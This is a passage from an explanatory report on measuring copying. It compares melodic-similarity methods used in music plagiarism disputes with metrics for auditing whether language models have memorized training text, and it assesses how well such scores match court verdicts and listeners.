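A longer example shows how multiplying rates can mislead. Suppose two songs share three phrases in the same order. One melody in 600 contains the opening phrase, one in 100 contains the middle phrase, and one in 50 contains the closing phrase. (The first rate comes from RISM, and the other two are invented.) Multiplying the rates gives 1 in 3 million, which seems to prove copying.

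Multiplication is valid only if the phrases are independent, so that having one doesn't make the others more likely. Musical phrases rarely are, because the chords and style that suit one phrase also suit the next. Suppose a fifth of the songs with the opening phrase continue with the middle one, and a quarter of those finish with the closing one. The run then occurs in 1 song in 12,000, so we would expect about 117 instances in a collection of 1.4 million melodies, compared with fewer than one if the phrases were independent.

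Musicologize calls this the *Collins* error, after a 1968 California case in which an expert multiplied the probabilities of several traits to make a defendant's innocence look impossible. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction, partly because nobody had shown that the traits were independent. Musicologize adds that analysts usually pick the shared combination after hearing both songs, which inflates the result much as reporting only the highest of several scores does. With 50 possible combinations at 1 in 12,000 each, the chance of at least one match could be as high as 1 in 240.

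Searching for the whole run is better because it avoids multiplying the rates of its parts. If the run appears nowhere in 1.4 million melodies, its rate is probably below about 1 in 470,000. That is strong evidence if the collection resembles the disputed songs and the searcher didn't choose the run for its rarity.

### Why text can be likely without memorization

An auditor faces the same problem with stock phrases, license clauses and famous quotations, since a model can produce them without having learned them from the book at issue.

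Text has one advantage over music, which is that the model under audit can supply the probabilities. Call the opening of a passage p, for prefix, and the rest s, for suffix. The generation probability of the suffix is

P(s | p) = P(first token | p) × P(second token | p and first token) × ...

and so on to the end. Each factor takes account of everything before it, so the sum avoids the *Collins* error. Fifty tokens at 90% each have a combined probability of about 0.5%. At 50% each, it is less than one in a quadrillion.

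A model may assign a suffix high probability because the suffix is common everywhere or because the model associates it with this particular prefix. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model might well complete with "John Doe" because that name is a stock placeholder.

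### Training with and without the passage

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to train the model again without the passage. In 2023 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues defined counterfactual memorization this way:

mem(x) = average of L(A(S), x) over training sets S that contain x, minus average of L(A(S′), x) over training sets S′ that do not

Here x is the passage, A is the training procedure, and L measures how well the resulting model does on x, for example its chance of completing the passage. As a made-up example, if models complete an email sign-off 90% of the time when they have trained on it and 88% when they haven't, the sign-off's score is 0.02. If they complete a paragraph of a novel 60% of the time when they have trained on it and almost never when they haven't, the paragraph's score is about 0.6.

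Retraining a model for each passage isolates that passage's effect, but it takes too much computation for a large model. To test 50 passages, Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a small 124-million-parameter model 50 times for each random seed.

If 500 websites carry a song's chorus and the auditor removes only one of them, the retrained model has still been trained on the other 499 and will probably complete the chorus just as well. The score for the removed page will therefore be near zero, which is accurate for that page but very misleading about whether the model has memorized the chorus. To find that out, the auditor has to remove all 500 copies together.

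### The prior-aware metric

Tiwari and colleagues propose a cheaper test that needs no retraining. It counts a passage as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first is the usual requirement that the model be reasonably likely to produce the suffix after its own prefix. The second compares that with P(s), the suffix's average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If the model gives "John Doe" a 20% chance after the murder sentence and 5% after random text, the ratio is 4. If it gives a rare surname 20% and 0.01%, the ratio is 2,000. (These percentages are invented.)

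They set m at 0.01 for suffixes of four tokens and at 0.0001 for suffixes of 50 tokens; the latter is an average probability of about 83% per token. They estimated P(s) from 5,000 random prefixes and repeated the estimate five times. To set n for each model, they averaged the ratio over a list of stock texts, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

They checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization in two experiments. In the first, they used 50 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with names of varying frequency as the suffixes. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounted for about half the variation in the other. In the second, they planted 25 target sequences in small training sets, in mixtures ranging from 180 loose variants and no exact copies to 60 exact copies and no variants. Both scores rose as exact copies replaced variants.

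They then ran the metric on two families of models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under a generation-probability test alone failed the second condition. The share was highest for four-token names, many of them politicians and countries. Each sequence in a 2023 extraction contest, prefix and suffix together, occurs only once in the training data. About 40% also failed in a sample from that contest, so a passage can be unique in a corpus and still have a predictable ending.

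These figures are good evidence that short matches overstate memorization. The metric is less reliable for judging a single passage.

- A suffix can be predictable from its prefix without being common elsewhere. After "101, 102, 103", any decent model will continue with "104, 105, 106", which it would rarely produce after random text. The ratio is high although the model needn't have memorized that list.
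- The ratio can miss boilerplate. Tiwari and colleagues say the metric filters out generic text, but their own high-scoring examples include a store's refund terms, and they note that such boilerplate appears verbatim many times on the web. Refund terms rarely follow random text, so they look closely tied to their prefix.
- Low scores can be odd too. One long passage with a ratio of 1.48 is a scene of fiction in which a ship's purser asks a woman called Emma whether she can read and write. Few web pages can contain that scene, so commonness is a poor explanation for its score.
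- The threshold n is an average over stock texts, so unless they all have the same ratio, at least one scores above it. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees no fixed false positive rate.

The estimate of P(s) is also less reliable than the paper's proof suggests. The proof caps the typical error at about 0.007 for 5,000 prefixes, but the true average for a rare suffix may be far smaller than that, and the metric divides by this average. The real error may be much lower than the cap, but an auditor should still repeat the estimate with fresh prefixes and treat the metric as a way to rank passages for closer inspection, which is roughly how Tiwari and colleagues describe it.

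### Counting a passage in the training corpus

If the training data is available, the auditor can count how often the shared text appears in it, as the musicologists did with RISM. The usual unit is an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. In WikiText, "United States of America" appears about 500 times and "Starlicide", a bird poison, once. If n is too small, almost everything looks common, as with Frieler and Müllensiefen's melody snippets, and if it is too large, one changed comma hides a match. A sensible approach is to search several lengths, fixed in advance, and to normalize the corpus in the same way as the output.

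When a developer keeps its training data secret, the auditor has to search a public collection of web text instead. Finding no match there doesn't show that a passage is uncommon, because the collection may be missing texts that contain it. A search of soul songs has the same limitation.

A large count is ambiguous because people may have written the phrase independently many times or copied one text many times. The auditor can usually tell which happened by reading the text around each hit.

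| Passage | Hits | Text around the hits | What a match in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email sign-off | Very many | Different each time | Ordinary prediction |
| A clause from a software license | Very many | The rest of the license | Memorized, from no particular copy |
| The chorus of a hit song | Hundreds | The rest of the lyrics | Memorized, and still someone's property |
| A paragraph from an obscure novel | One | The rest of the novel | Memorized from the novel, if the match is long enough |

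The comparison with music can mislead when the passage is a chorus. A musicologist's search results count against the claimant because they are older than the disputed song, whereas most web pages with the chorus are later copies of it. An auditor who discounts every passage by its raw frequency would discount the most famous books and songs the most, and these are probably the ones a model has memorized best. It is better to count independent sources, grouping all copies of one text together and dating the earliest. The earliest source of a Bible verse quoted in a novel is the Bible, while the earliest source of the novelist's own words is the novel, even if a thousand fan sites quote them.

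Grouping copies answers the question about ownership, but the raw count still matters for memorization because each copy in the training data gives the model another chance to learn the passage. Developers often remove near-identical documents before training, so the auditor should count copies in the data the model trained on. Removing those documents can miss a quotation that appears in a thousand otherwise different pages.

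## How melodic similarity is calculated

Once an expert has settled which notes to compare, a program can do the counting. Two invented melodies are short enough to score by hand:

Melody A: C D E G E D C C

Melody B: C D E G F D C

B replaces the fifth note of A and omits the last. Most people would hear the two as versions of the same tune, but their similarity score can range from 12.5% to 100%, depending on the method.

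### What to keep of each melody

*Computational Features for Symbolic Melody Analysis* (Whyatt and Harrison, 2026) explains that Melsim, a software package for comparing melodies, calculates similarity in two steps. A transformation reduces each melody to one aspect, such as pitch, and a similarity measure then compares the reduced versions. The transformation determines which differences can affect the score.

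| Representation | Melody A | What it ignores, besides timing |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pitch, as piano-key numbers | 60 62 64 67 64 62 60 60 | Nothing |
| Pitch class | C D E G E D C C | The octave |
| Interval, in semitones | +2 +2 +3 −3 −2 −2 0 | The key and the octave |
| Contour | up up up down down down same | The key, the octave and the size of each step |

Comparing melodies by absolute pitch or pitch class works only when both are in the same key, and software that transposes them sometimes picks the wrong key. Janssen, van Kranenburg and Volk (2017), in *Finding Occurrences of Melodic Segments in Folk Songs Employing Symbolic Similarity Measures*, matched the keys of Dutch folk songs automatically and got 93.3% of pairs right, so about one pair in 15 had a meaningless score. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *How Close to the Theme?*, a study of computer-generated game music,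 tried all twelve keys for one of their measures and kept the best result. That is safer for related melodies, but it also raises the scores of unrelated ones, so an auditor would have to try all twelve keys on the controls too.

Intervals avoid the problem, because a tune has the same intervals in every key. But changing one note alters two intervals, so where A has −3 −2, B has −2 −3. Savage and Atkinson (2015), in *Automatic Tune Family Identification by Musical Sequence Alignment*, tried both representations on 26 English and Japanese folk tunes from four families. With notes relative to the home note, their program placed every tune closest to a member of its own family, for a score of 1. With intervals, the score fell to 0.88. But they had chosen the program's settings for the note version on the same 26 tunes, so the comparison favors notes.

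Comparing only contour, by contrast, removes the effect of the wrong note, because B's contour is identical to that of A's first seven notes. This can be reasonable, since listeners easily notice changes of direction and remember a new melody's contour better than its exact intervals. But contour has only three symbols, so unrelated melodies will often match.

Rhythm needs similar choices. Whyatt and Harrison write the opening of "Happy Birthday" as the times between successive notes, measured in beats: 0.75, 0.25, 1, 1, 1. Dividing each number by the one before gives 0.333, 4, 1, 1, and these ratios stay the same at any tempo. Many melodic measures, including those behind the scores below, leave rhythm out.

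### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-note changes that turn one melody into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or substitutes a note. A program finds it by filling in a grid, in which d(i, j) is the distance between the first i notes of one melody and the first j notes of the other:

d(i, j) = d(i−1, j−1) if note i and note j are the same

d(i, j) = 1 + the smallest of d(i−1, j), d(i, j−1) and d(i−1, j−1) if they differ

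The edges of the grid are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, because turning i notes into nothing takes i deletions. The last cell gives the distance, which for A and B is 2, from one substitution (F for E) and one deletion (the final C).

Two edits matter more in a melody of eight notes than in one of 80, so analysts usually divide by length:

normalized edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer melody

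*YuE2* (2026), a paper on a music generator, uses this formula to check how closely recovered melodies follow a reference score. Dividing by the longer length keeps the result between 0 and 1, because turning one melody into the other never takes more edits than the longer one has notes. A and B score 1 − 2/8 = 75%. The same formula gives 1 − 3/7 = 57% on intervals and 1 − 1/7 = 86% on contours.

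### Percent melodic identity

Savage and Atkinson borrowed their measure from biology. Biologists compare proteins as strings of 20 amino acids, and a melody is similarly a string over an alphabet of 12 pitch classes. The program lines up the two strings, leaving gaps where one has extra notes, and then applies

percent melodic identity = 100 × identical aligned notes / ((L1 + L2) / 2)

where L1 and L2 are the lengths of the two melodies. A and B have six identical notes and an average length of 7.5, so they score 6/7.5 = 80%. Savage and Atkinson divide by the average because it seems to give the most consistent results when one melody has long insertions or deletions.

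Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) apply the formula to lawsuits in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*. They first transpose both melodies to C and give every note the same duration.

The formula leaves out the gap penalty, a setting that controls how strongly the aligning program avoids gaps and can change the result a great deal. Suppose a third melody drops A's opening C and adds a G at the end, giving D E G E D C C G. With a low penalty, the program shifts this melody by one place and finds seven identical notes, for a score of 87.5%. With a high penalty, it pairs the notes in order and finds one, for 12.5%.

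*Exploring factors for melodic diversification of folk songs in the Ryukyu Archipelago* uses two of Savage and Atkinson's gap-opening penalties, 12 for telling tune families apart and 0.8 for aligning tunes already known to be related. In a plagiarism dispute, nobody yet knows whether the melodies are related, so the penalty is one more choice to fix before scoring.

Even unrelated melodies usually score above zero, because most tunes use the same few notes. To estimate how much similarity chance would produce, Savage and Atkinson shuffled one melody of each pair 100 times and compared the pair's real score with the scores from the shuffled versions. By this test, 22 of the 26 tunes fell into distinct families. Shuffling probably understates chance similarity, though, because real melodies move mostly by small steps and tend to settle on the home note. Two unrelated melodies are therefore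 likely to have more in common than a melody and a shuffled one. Real melodies by writers who could not have copied each other would make a better comparison.

### Counting shared patterns

Instead of aligning whole melodies, a program can cut each one into short overlapping patterns and count how many the two share. These are the n-grams used to search a training corpus, with intervals in place of words. Using patterns of two intervals, the example gives:

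- A only: (+3, −3), (−2, −2), (−2, 0)
- both: (+2, +2), (+2, +3), (−3, −2)
- B only: (+3, −2), (−2, −3)

A has six patterns, B has five, and they share three. With A as the reference, the overlap is 3/6 = 50%. Jaccard overlap, a symmetric score, divides by the eight different patterns found in either melody, which gives 3/8 = 37.5%.

One of the three shared patterns, (−3, −2), is a false match. It comes from G E D in A and from F D C in B, which are different notes in different places. Longer patterns reduce false matches but make the score more sensitive to small changes in a melody. With three intervals per pattern, only the opening (+2, +2, +3) is still shared, and the Jaccard overlap drops to 1/8 = 12.5%. Luo and colleagues use this three-interval version, and of their measures it followed listeners' ratings most closely.

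Pattern counts depend little on the order of phrases. If a songwriter swapped the two halves of A, giving E D C C C D E G, four of A's six patterns would remain. This helps catch a copyist who rearranges a tune, but it also means the shared patterns may never occur together as a recognizable phrase.

### Giving rare patterns more weight

The musicologists Marc Pendzich and Daniel Müllensiefen built the search for prior art into the score. They weight each pattern by its inverse document frequency, a measure from text search:

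IDF(pattern) = log(number of melodies in the collection / number that contain the pattern)

A pattern found in every melody gets a weight of 0. In Pendzich and Müllensiefen's worked example, "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the weights come from a database of about 14,000 pop songs going back to the 1950s. The opening pattern, a repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones, has a weight of 1.57, while a repeated note followed by a step down has a weight of 0.16.

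They can also multiply each weight by the pattern's share of its own melody, then compare the two songs' resulting profiles with a correlation formula. As written, every sum in the formula includes only shared patterns. A and B therefore score 100%, as would any two melodies with exactly one pattern in common, regardless of how much of either tune matches.

Weighting patterns one at a time has other drawbacks. The single leap in "Twinkle" falls inside two overlapping patterns, with weights of 1.57 and 1.36, so the score counts it twice. A long run of common patterns gets little weight, however unusual their order. The results also depend on the collection of melodies used, since a figure that is rare in Dutch folk song may be very common in hip-hop. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases*, analyze disputes from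 1946 to 2023, but they divide melodies into word-like units of varying length using a vocabulary learned from more than 18,000 Dutch folk melodies.

### Whose song goes in the denominator

In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a general formula for similarity that allows the comparison to be lopsided. Applied to a claimant's melody s and a defendant's melody t, it is

similarity(s, t) = f(shared) / (f(shared) + α × f(only in s) + β × f(only in t))

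Here f adds up the patterns, with or without rarity weights, and α and β set how much each melody's unshared patterns count against a match. Suppose A is the claimant's melody, and that in a collection of 1,000 melodies the patterns (+2, +2), (−2, −2) and (−2, 0) each occur in 500 and the other five each occur in 100. With base-10 logarithms, the rarity weights are about 0.3 for the three common patterns and 1 for the others.

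| Unshared patterns that count | α, β | Each pattern counts equally | Weighted by rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both songs' | 1, 1 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 2.3/5.9 = 39% |
| Claimant's only | 1, 0 | 3/6 = 50% | 2.3/3.9 = 59% |
| Defendant's only | 0, 1 | 3/5 = 60% | 2.3/4.3 = 53% |

The unweighted score is higher when the defendant's song is the denominator, but the weighted score is higher when the claimant's song is the denominator, because the patterns missing from the defendant's song are mostly common ones.

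The choice of denominator matters most when the works differ in length. Suppose a songwriter puts a whole 12-note jingle into a long song. The jingle has 10 patterns, and the song has 150, including those 10. The score is 100% if the denominator is the claimant's work, the jingle, and 7% if it is the defendant's, the song. If an advertiser instead takes the 12 notes from the song to make a jingle, the song is the claimant's work, so the score is 7% with the claimant's work as the denominator and 100% with the defendant's.

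British law offers a reason to measure similarity against the claimant's song. In a case about fabric designs, the House of Lords held that whether a part is substantial depends on its importance to the copyright work, not to the defendant's. *Singing from the same sheet* (Müllensiefen and Cason) matches this principle to setting β to 0, and the rarity weights to the rule against protecting commonplace ideas. This version of the formula also agreed best with verdicts in a small set of US cases.

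The weakest part of that argument is the assumption that rare patterns are important. An awkward leap in the second verse that nobody remembers gets more weight than a famous hook made of ordinary steps. Ignoring the defendant's unshared patterns also favors the claimant when the defendant's song is long, since a longer song contains more patterns by chance. In the extreme case, a file containing every possible melody would score 100% against any tune. Near-verbatim recall for text also uses the reference work as its denominator, but it counts only long blocks, so accidental matches are much rarer.

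Sometimes the question determines the denominator. *Evaluating Music Context Preservation* (2025) tests software that edits recordings, and divides by the number of patterns in the original to measure how much of it survives. The choice matters more for an expert witness. In *Selle v. Gibb*, the matching notes were 71% of one passage, 60% of the other and 65% of their average length. With a threshold of two-thirds, the choice of denominator would decide the case, because only the first figure exceeds it.

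### Why a threshold belongs to one metric

All these scores describe the same two melodies:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Percent melodic identity | 6/7.5 | 80% |
| Normalized edit similarity, notes | 1 − 2/8 | 75% |
| Normalized edit similarity, intervals | 1 − 3/7 | 57% |
| Shared interval pairs, A as reference | 3/6 | 50% |
| Shared interval pairs, symmetric | 3/8 | 37.5% |
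| Shared interval triples, symmetric | 1/8 | 12.5% |

A threshold of 70% flags the pair under the top two methods and clears it under the rest. The methods also disagree about which pairs are more alike, so no conversion table can make their thresholds equivalent. When the songwriter swaps the halves of A, the swapped version has a percent melodic identity of at most 50%, compared with 80% for B. Its symmetric overlap of interval pairs is also 50%, compared with 37.5% for B. A 60% threshold on percent melodic identity therefore flags B and clears the swapped version, while a 45% threshold on symmetric overlap does the reverse.

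Luo and colleagues' data show the same problem in real music. They scored 3,304 pairs of sections from Super Mario pieces. The ranking from a measure based on how often each note occurs had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking from another note-count measure, but only 0.30 to 0.42 with those from measures of melody, rhythm and note length. The measures' scales also differ. The average gap between sections the researchers had labeled highly similar and those labeled dissimilar was 0.249 on the melody measure and 0.065 on the note-count measure.

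A published threshold therefore applies only to scores calculated by the same method, including the representation, the pattern length or gap penalty, the denominator and the rule for choosing passages. If any of these changes, the analyst has to set the threshold again.

### When only the chorus matches

Averaging over whole songs can hide a copied passage. Suppose two songs have 200 notes each, and the defendant copied a 20-note chorus exactly. If 30% of the remaining 180 notes match by chance, the songs share 20 + 54 = 74 notes, for a percent melodic identity of 37%. Two unrelated songs would score 30%, and the chorus alone would score 100%.

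Changing the denominator does not solve this. Park and colleagues cite *Hawkes & Sons v. Paramount* (1934), where a court found infringement in the copying of 20 seconds, or 8%, of the claimant's four-minute work.

Yuan and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring only the disputed segments, which lasted 25 seconds on average. This works when a lawsuit has already identified the segments, but an auditor looking for copying that nobody has alleged needs a program to find them.

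Local alignment, a method that also comes from biology, does this. Janssen and colleagues use it to look for a short phrase inside a longer melody. The program fills in a grid as it does for edit distance, but it adds up rewards instead of costs:

S(i, j) = the largest of 0, S(i−1, j−1) + 1 for a match or − 1 for a mismatch, S(i−1, j) − 0.5 and S(i, j−1) − 0.5

Because no cell can fall below 0, poorly matching notes before a matching passage don't lower its score. The similarity is the highest value in the grid divided by the number of notes in the phrase being searched for. Searching for A in B gives four matches, a mismatch and two more matches, for a similarity of 5/8, or 62.5%. Searching for the 20-note chorus in the defendant's song gives 20/20.

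Janssen and colleagues tested six methods on 360 Dutch folk songs in which three experts had marked matching phrases. Local alignment was one of the two best once they had adjusted the keys. Its weakness is that it can match a phrase anywhere in a song. A five-note phrase has nearly 200 places to match in a 200-note song, so a high score for a short phrase means little unless we know how often unrelated songs score as high.

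### The bipartite matching detector

*Fine-Grained Music Plagiarism Detection* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2021) presents an older program for finding copied passages within whole songs, the Bipartite Melody Matching Detector, which is designed for written melodies.

1. It converts each melody into differences between neighboring notes in pitch and duration, so that changes of key and speed don't matter.
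2. It cuts both melodies into overlapping clips of equal length.
3. It calculates the edit distance between every clip of one song and every clip of the other. Insertions and deletions cost 1, and a substitution costs more when the notes differ more or fall on a strong beat.
4. It turns each distance d into a weight, ln(1 + e^(−d)) / ln 2. A distance of 0 gives 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.45 and a distance of 3 gives 0.07, so near-exact clips dominate.
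5. It pairs the clips one to one so as to get the best total, a standard problem called bipartite matching.

As printed, the substitution formula multiplies the penalty by zero unless both notes fall on the downbeat, so any other substitution would not count as a difference. The program probably doesn't do that, but anyone reimplementing it from the paper would have to check.

Real plagiarism cases are scarce, so Liu and colleagues tuned the program mainly on an artificial set of 2,000 pieces. To make it, they either shuffled a song's segments or inserted a fragment into an unrelated song after changing the fragment's key, its note lengths or, using a neural network, both its melody and rhythm. They tested whether the program ranked a song's true counterpart first among the candidates.

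The full program succeeded on 24 of 29 real pairs of songs, against 22 for the best rival, a pattern-counting method, but a difference of two pairs is too small to separate the methods. The evidence that cutting and matching clips helps is more persuasive. A simpler version of the program succeeded on 14 of the 29 pairs without this step and on 20 with it. On artificial pairs whose melody a neural network had rewritten, the full program succeeded only 33% of the time, and the rivals 14% or less.

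All 29 real pairs were cases of plagiarism, so the test can't show how often the program would wrongly flag a song as plagiarized. Ranking doesn't require a threshold, and Liu and colleagues leave users to choose their own.

### Measures learned from examples

The methods described so far need a written melody, and someone has to decide in advance which differences matter. A learned measure instead uses a neural network that learns this from pairs of recordings. For *MelodySim*, Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025) made three variations of each of 1,568 instrumental pieces stored as digital scores, for a total of 6,272 recordings including the originals. Their software identified the melody and kept it nearly intact while changing instruments, removing other parts, breaking up chords, and altering key and tempo.

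They then cut the recordings into 10-second windows and trained the network on triplets: a window, the same passage in another variation, and a window from a different song. The network converts each window into a list of numbers, and training penalizes it by

max(distance to the same passage − distance to the other song + 1, 0)

The penalty is zero when the other song is at least one unit farther away than the variation. A final layer converts the differences between two windows into a similarity score from 0 to 1.

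The program compares whole songs by checking every window of one against every window of the other. It counts two windows as a match if their similarity is above 0.5, and flags the songs if more than 20% of the windows in each have a match. A four-minute song has 24 windows, so at least five must match. A copied passage of 20 seconds, as in *Hawkes*, would fall in two or three windows, so the program would not flag the songs unless the passage was repeated.

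On 78 pieces kept out of training, the program was 97% accurate. It caught essentially all the variations and wrongly flagged 6% of the pairs of different songs. The test was easy because one in seven matching pairs was a recording compared with itself, and the different songs were paired at random, with no attempt to find unrelated songs that sound alike. Lu and colleagues did not test the program on real plagiarism cases.

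It's also unclear how much the program responds to melody. In matching songs it marked large blocks of windows as similar, where a melody detector should have picked out the repeats. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that it may be sensitive to texture. This may be because the training pairs shared a good deal more than melody. In the team's listening test, twelve people rated matching pairs 4.5 out of 7 for similarity of melody and 3.9 for similarity of everything else. *SSIMuse* (2025), which proposes a measure that needs no training, says it is uncertain how well learned measures work on music unlike their training data.

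The latest work has moved from judging two excerpts by a single distance to using their differences on many separate measurements. In *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026) took 20-second excerpts from 70 real plagiarism allegations and had music generators produce new versions of them. They measured similarity with a neural network that was built to recognize cover versions and represents each excerpt as 1,024 numbers. A single threshold on the distance between excerpts detected 31% of the human copies and 15% of the AI versions. A classifier trained on how much each of the 1,024 numbers differed detected 87% of the human copies and 57% of the AI versions.

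The improvement comes partly from how Koutsikos and colleagues built the test. They chose many of the non-matching pairs because the same network placed them close together, and a threshold on its distances is bound to get those pairs wrong. The matches the classifier reported were also wrong more often on the AI versions, 25% against 16%. An earlier version of the classifier scored nearly as well with only five indicators of whether an excerpt contained singing as it did with the musical measurements added. The indicators revealed how the researchers had made each pair, so Koutsikos and colleagues removed them.

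## How well similarity scores match verdicts and listeners

A melodic similarity score is useful only if it agrees with outside judgments about which songs copied which. Most researchers who have checked this used court verdicts, the closest thing to an official answer. Others asked listeners, and a few made the copies themselves.

### Tests against court verdicts

Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009), in *Court decisions on music plagiarism and the predictive value of similarity algorithms*, tested several similarity formulas against the rulings in 20 US cases about melody. The courts had found infringement in 7 cases and rejected it in 13, according to Pendzich and Müllensiefen's slides. For each formula, they looked for the threshold that matched the most verdicts. The best formulas, which used Tversky's approach to similarity, matched 18 of the 20.

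They also reported the AUC, which rates a score without requiring a threshold. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the share of infringing cases flagged against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen infringing case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-infringing one. An AUC of 1 means the infringing case always scores higher, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

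*Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020) used 14 of those 20 cases and added 3 from Japan. Courts found infringement in 9 of the 17. Pairing each infringing case with each of the other 8 gives 72 pairs, and the infringing case had the higher percent melodic identity in 44 of them, for an AUC of 0.61. The best threshold, 46.8%, matched 12 of the 17 verdicts (71%). It flagged 8 of the 9 infringing cases and 4 of the 8 others, a false positive rate of 50%.

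The team also tried Musly, a program that compares the general sound of two recordings rather than their tunes. It also matched 12 verdicts, but only one of its five errors was in a case the earlier method got wrong. Twenty listeners judged whether the second song infringed the first. They agreed with the courts 58% of the time after hearing the recordings, 54% after hearing only the melodies on a piano, and 49% after reading only the lyrics.

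In 2023, Yuan and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 cases from seven jurisdictions, including the earlier 17 and some disputes about lyrics or rhythm. Courts had found infringement in 18 of the 40. The best threshold for percent melodic identity, now 44.6%, matched 30 verdicts (75%), and the best threshold for Musly matched 27 (68%). Of 51 new listeners, 28 heard the recordings, and their ratings matched 33 verdicts (83%). Ratings based on lyrics alone matched verdicts no better than chance.

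The 83% comes from averaging 28 people's similarity ratings for each pair of songs and then finding the best threshold. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, and the threshold corrects for the listeners' reluctance to call anything infringement. When individual listeners said directly whether a song infringed, they agreed with the court on 58% of cases on average, and always answering "no" would have matched 55%.

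Yuan and colleagues concluded that listeners predict verdicts better than algorithms do, but the gap between the listeners' 83% accuracy and the melody score's 75% is three cases. Even if the listeners were right on every case the melody score got right, plus those three, chance would produce a gap that large between two equally good methods about a quarter of the time. When the team combined the measures in one statistical model, the listeners' ratings, the melody score and Musly's score carried about the same weight.

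Park and colleagues reported the highest figures. Their method, Mel2word, writes each step from one note to the next as a short code for its direction, size and timing. It then repeatedly merges the two codes that most often occur together into a longer unit, which is also a common way to build a language model's tokens. A neural network represents each unit as a list of 512 numbers, based on the units that tend to surround it, and a weighted average of these lists represents the whole melody. Park and colleagues reviewed 314 cases and analyzed 108. Their method matched 94% of verdicts on the 17 cases from 2020 and 79% on 39 of the 40 from 2023. Across the larger set, it tracked listeners' ratings better than verdicts.

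### How much of the accuracy is luck

Accuracy figures need a baseline for comparison. With 7 findings of infringement and 13 of no infringement, a program that always answers "no infringement" is right 65% of the time. A threshold tuned on those cases is at least that accurate, because setting it above every similarity score would clear everyone. The 90% accuracy from 2009 therefore means 18 correct answers, compared with 13 for that program.

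Tuning also lets a score profit from coincidence. Suppose a score has nothing to do with copying, so that the verdicts might as well be shuffled at random among the cases. For any result better than the majority guess, the chance that the score's best threshold still matches at least k verdicts is

C(n, k) / C(n, m)

where n is the number of cases, m is the number of infringing ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 12 matches out of 17 this gives 6,188/24,310, or about 25%. A coin gets 12 or more out of 17 right only 7% of the time, and the difference is entirely the benefit of choosing the threshold after seeing the verdicts. Yuan and colleagues themselves put the chance at 26% and wrote that they had probably overfitted, meaning that they had fitted the threshold to accidents of the sample.

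| Test | Infringing / not | Majority guess | Accuracy at best threshold | Chance for a meaningless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müllensiefen and Pendzich, best formula | 7 / 13 | 65% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2020, either algorithm | 9 / 8 | 53% | 71% | 25% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023, melody | 18 / 22 | 55% | 75% | 0.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023, Musly | 18 / 22 | 55% | 68% | 11% |
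| Yuan and colleagues, 2023, listeners | 18 / 22 | 55% | 83% | 0.02% |
| Park and colleagues, 17 cases | 9 / 8 | 53% | 94% | 0.07% |
| Park and colleagues, 39 cases | 18 / 21 | 54% | 79% | 0.1% |

Most of the values in the last column are small, so melodic similarity is related to verdicts. But the column assumes that each team tried only one score. Müllensiefen and Cason chart eight formulas from the 2009 study, which raises the chance that one of them would do that well by luck to at most 2%. Park and colleagues had far more options: five vocabularies, three ways of encoding notes and eight weightings, or up to 120 combinations before counting the ways to normalize scores. Their best settings for the 17 cases differ from those for the 39, and on the 39, the vocabulary with the best accuracy differs from the one with the best AUC. Luck is still unlikely to explain 16 matches out of 17, but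 users should not expect 94% accuracy on new lawsuits.

Small samples also leave the true accuracy very uncertain. For 12 out of 17, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result) runs from 44% to 90%, which includes both a program worse than a coin flip and a very good one. For 18 out of 20, the interval is 68% to 99%. Neither interval accounts for the tuning of the threshold.

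A fairer test is to hide one case, pick the threshold that works best for the others, and apply it to the hidden one. Repeating this for each of the 17 cases, using the published melody scores, matches the verdict in 11 of them, or 65%. The threshold is unstable partly because two cases with opposite verdicts both score 45%.

In the 2023 study, Yuan and colleagues also applied older thresholds to the 40 cases. The 46.8% threshold from 2020 matched 28 verdicts and a 50% threshold from a 2018 study by Savage and others matched 27, while the retuned threshold matched 30. If the original 17 cases scored as they had before, the 2020 threshold matched 16 of the 23 new verdicts (70%), two more than always answering "no" would have matched (61%). This small improvement is the best evidence that percent melodic identity can predict verdicts in cases that were not used to set the threshold.

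Musly's threshold lost more, falling from 68% to 60%. One likely reason is that Musly adjusts each score according to the other recordings in the collection, so the score for two songs can change when the collection grows.

Scores also depend on the transcription. When Yuan and colleagues prepared the 2020 study, they found that several melodies from the earlier research didn't match the recordings or covered sections of different lengths. With corrected melodies and a new threshold, the 2020 study got two cases right that the 2018 study had got wrong, and three wrong that the 2018 study had got right. The same formula therefore gave different results in five of the 14 shared cases. Because those 14 cases were reused, the four studies are also much weaker confirmation than four independent studies would be.

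### Why verdicts are poor ground truth

Verdicts are a bad choice of ground truth (the answers a tester treats as correct), even if there were many more of them, because of how cases reach court and what decides them.

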